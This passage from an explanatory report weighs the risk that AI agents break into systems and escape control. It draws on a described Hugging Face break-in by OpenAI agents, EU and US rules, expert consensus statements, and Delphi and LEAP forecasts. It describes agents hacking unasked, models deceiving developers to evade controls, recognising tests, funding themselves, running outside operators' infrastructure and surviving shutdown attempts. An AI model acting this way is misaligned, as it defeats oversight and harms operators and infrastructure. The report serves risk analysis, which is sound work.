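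The law defines such an incident narrowly. The definition includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, so a developer whose agent did the same thing without deceiving anyone might not have to report it.

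The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

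These powers mainly cover models that a developer places on the European market. It is less clear how far they cover a model that an American company keeps in-house, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never intended to release.

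## What experts and forecasters expect

AI agents have never caused a catastrophe, so estimates of its probability have to rely on expert judgement rather than past cases. Groups of specialists have agreed on joint assessments, and individuals have given probabilities in surveys. All the surveys described here, and two of the three joint assessments, reflect views from before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. None of the surveys covered the whole chain of five claims.

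### Joint assessments

In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarised the evidence on advanced AI in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They thought AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. They also warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so developers could release a model without noticing its dangerous capabilities.

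In May, more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. In the resulting Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) judged that current capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control" in the strict sense. They saw growing evidence of abilities such as planning, evading oversight, obtaining money and computing power, and attacking computers, but not of a system that could combine them and stay beyond human control.

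They also described credible fears that some AI systems may soon become "invasive species in cyberspace". Some agents already earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. The comparison fits claim 4, because an invasive species can be almost impossible to remove even if it is neither hostile nor especially clever.

The Singapore judgement adds little independent support to the February report. It cites that report as its source, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chaired the report and helped to steer the Singapore meeting.

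The Singapore Consensus also reports that scientists broadly expected models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview to spread and cause disruption "within months". The recent AI-assisted attacks in Britain are only weak evidence that this has happened, because they exploited familiar weaknesses.

The third assessment came after the Hugging Face incident. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) considered what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and made years of progress in months. Their co-authors include Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They warned that systems more capable than those behind the Hugging Face attack "might continue operating outside of their operators' infrastructure" and form hard-to-contain networks. They gave no probability or date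 for this.

Much of their concern is about claim 3, because people who no longer do the research themselves may miss problems or fail to understand them.

How quickly this could happen depends partly on *r*, the returns to research effort. If AI does all the research, better software also means more or better researchers, but new ideas become harder to find. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the extra researchers outweigh this difficulty, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

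Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Using averages from these areas, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But in two of the three areas, the plausible range for *r* extends below 1, and a shortage of computing power could slow progress whatever the value of *r*. If progress did accelerate this much, developers would have much less time to learn from a first serious failure before they had far more capable agents.

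### A survey of 272 AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

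Three of the 24 risks are relevant to the scenario. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper itself gives them:

| Risk | No additional measures | With cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

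None of the three matches the scenario. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who misuse AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" includes hacking and self-replication, but also weapons development and manipulation. It covers harm caused by criminals, misaligned systems or accidents. The intervals show how precisely the survey measured the average, and individual experts disagreed far more than they suggest.

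The probabilities are also surprisingly high. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues caution against combining the estimates this way, because the same event could belong to several categories and one catastrophe could make another more likely. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and that each person rated only risks in their own field.

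### Forecasts of major harm

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June of that year.

One question was whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the two probabilities gives roughly 16% by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

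The Delphi results look high compared with these estimates. Both surveys used $100 billion as the financial threshold, but LEAP counted events with as few as 50 deaths and included any way AI might cause them. The implied 16% is still lower than the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. One likely reason is that the Delphi figures are averages and the LEAP figures are medians. If nine people answer 2% and a tenth answers 80%, the average is 9.8% but the median is 2%. The Delphi definition also included severe damage to democracy and civil rights, which LEAP did not count.

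LEAP's probabilities are much lower for a global catastrophe, which it defines as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of AI causing this at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the figures rise to 1% and 10%. LEAP's threshold is far above any in OpenAI's frameworks. For example, a cyberattack that killed 5,000 people would count as severe harm under the Preparedness Framework but not as a global catastrophe under LEAP's definition.

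### Forecasts about hacking

LEAP also asked about losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Even with rapid progress, experts saw only a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Many respondents expected fraud to be a main cause of the increase. Because these losses come from many separate crimes, they are weak evidence of how likely a single catastrophic break-in is.

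The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. A two-hour outage could have counted as significant disruption. The 67 forecasters' final estimate was 4%, and no such attack happened. This is weak evidence of their skill because they made that estimate just before the deadline, when little time was left for an attack. The question was also about governments misusing AI rather than AI agents acting without instructions.

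### Why the arrival of general AI is a separate question

Forecasts of when AI will match humans at most work often get more attention than forecasts about harm. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence imply. About half the variation in the experts' answers came from disagreement between them, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

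Someone who thinks general AI is decades away can still worry about agents that exploit security flaws. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need broader abilities, such as running a company or repairing a car. Conversely, general AI could arrive soon without causing a catastrophe if developers kept it under control.

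### Who disagrees about which claim

After the break-ins of July 2026, ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) quoted two analysts. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, asked how a rural hospital or an energy grid could defend itself if a technology company like Hugging Face could not. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, was concerned, "but not in a science fiction-y way". He thought the agents were following instructions and had found a hole in a badly built sandbox.

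The table compares their views with others:

| Claim | Thinks it holds or could hold | Doubts it or sees the problem differently |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents can find and use serious flaws | Almost everyone named here | Irregular, for fully hardened targets |
| 2. They do so unasked | Hausenloy; Chan and colleagues | Thorstad doubts that agents will seek power; Sundararajan and Milanov blame the people who build and instruct them |
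| 3. Nobody who understands is watching in time | Chan and colleagues, if AI takes over AI research | Narayanan and Kapoor expect bad behaviour to show up earlier, in less important settings |
| 4. The break-in spreads or reaches something vital | Amodei, who fears a botnet across the internet by September 2027 | Misra, who points out that the internet has no central switch |
| 5. Defenders fail to stop it | Hausenloy, for hospitals and power grids | LEAP panellists who expect smaller disasters to bring in protective rules |

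People who think the scenario is near and those who think it is remote disagree most about claim 5. Few still dispute claim 1, and the debate over claim 2 is now mainly about why and how often agents break in. Amodei's botnet would have to be persistent, meaning that defenders could not remove it. Those who consider a global catastrophe unlikely often expect a smaller disaster to come first and prompt governments to act.

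LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Others think different risks deserve more concern. LEAP's forecasters considered errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure one of the most likely causes of a major disaster, alongside cyberattacks. Such an error can cut off power or water without any agent breaking in. When the Delphi experts chose their three greatest concerns, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk, but 24% included the concentration of power and 22% included disinformation and influence. People with these concerns may accept all five claims as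 possible and still want governments to focus on other risks.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Experts' recent forecasts of what AI can do have been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* noted that benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. AISI also underestimated how quickly models were improving at hacking. Forecasts that assume slow progress therefore deserve less weight. But an expert who underestimated how quickly agents would learn to hack may still be right that defenders will stop them.

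The wording of a question can also mislead the people who report the results. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an early report after a critic found an error involving a question that asked panellists to predict other people's judgements, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

Company leaders know things that outsiders do not, such as how unreleased models behave, but they also have a commercial interest in what they say about risk. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its abilities, and strict rules may be easier for a large developer to follow than for a small rival. Leaders may also play down a risk when it threatens a product launch. Pachocki and Clark have such interests too, but many of their co-authors work at universities, and readers can check the paper's calculations, whereas Amodei published none for his 6-to-12-month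 forecast.

The lack of past catastrophes is harder to overcome. Even superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that were settled within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting catastrophes caused by AI agents. Building one by waiting would be slow. If the risk were constant, ten years without a catastrophe would still be consistent with a risk as high as 26% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. Forecasters could build a more useful record on smaller questions, such as whether an agent will keep running on other people's computers for a week after its developer tries to shut it down.
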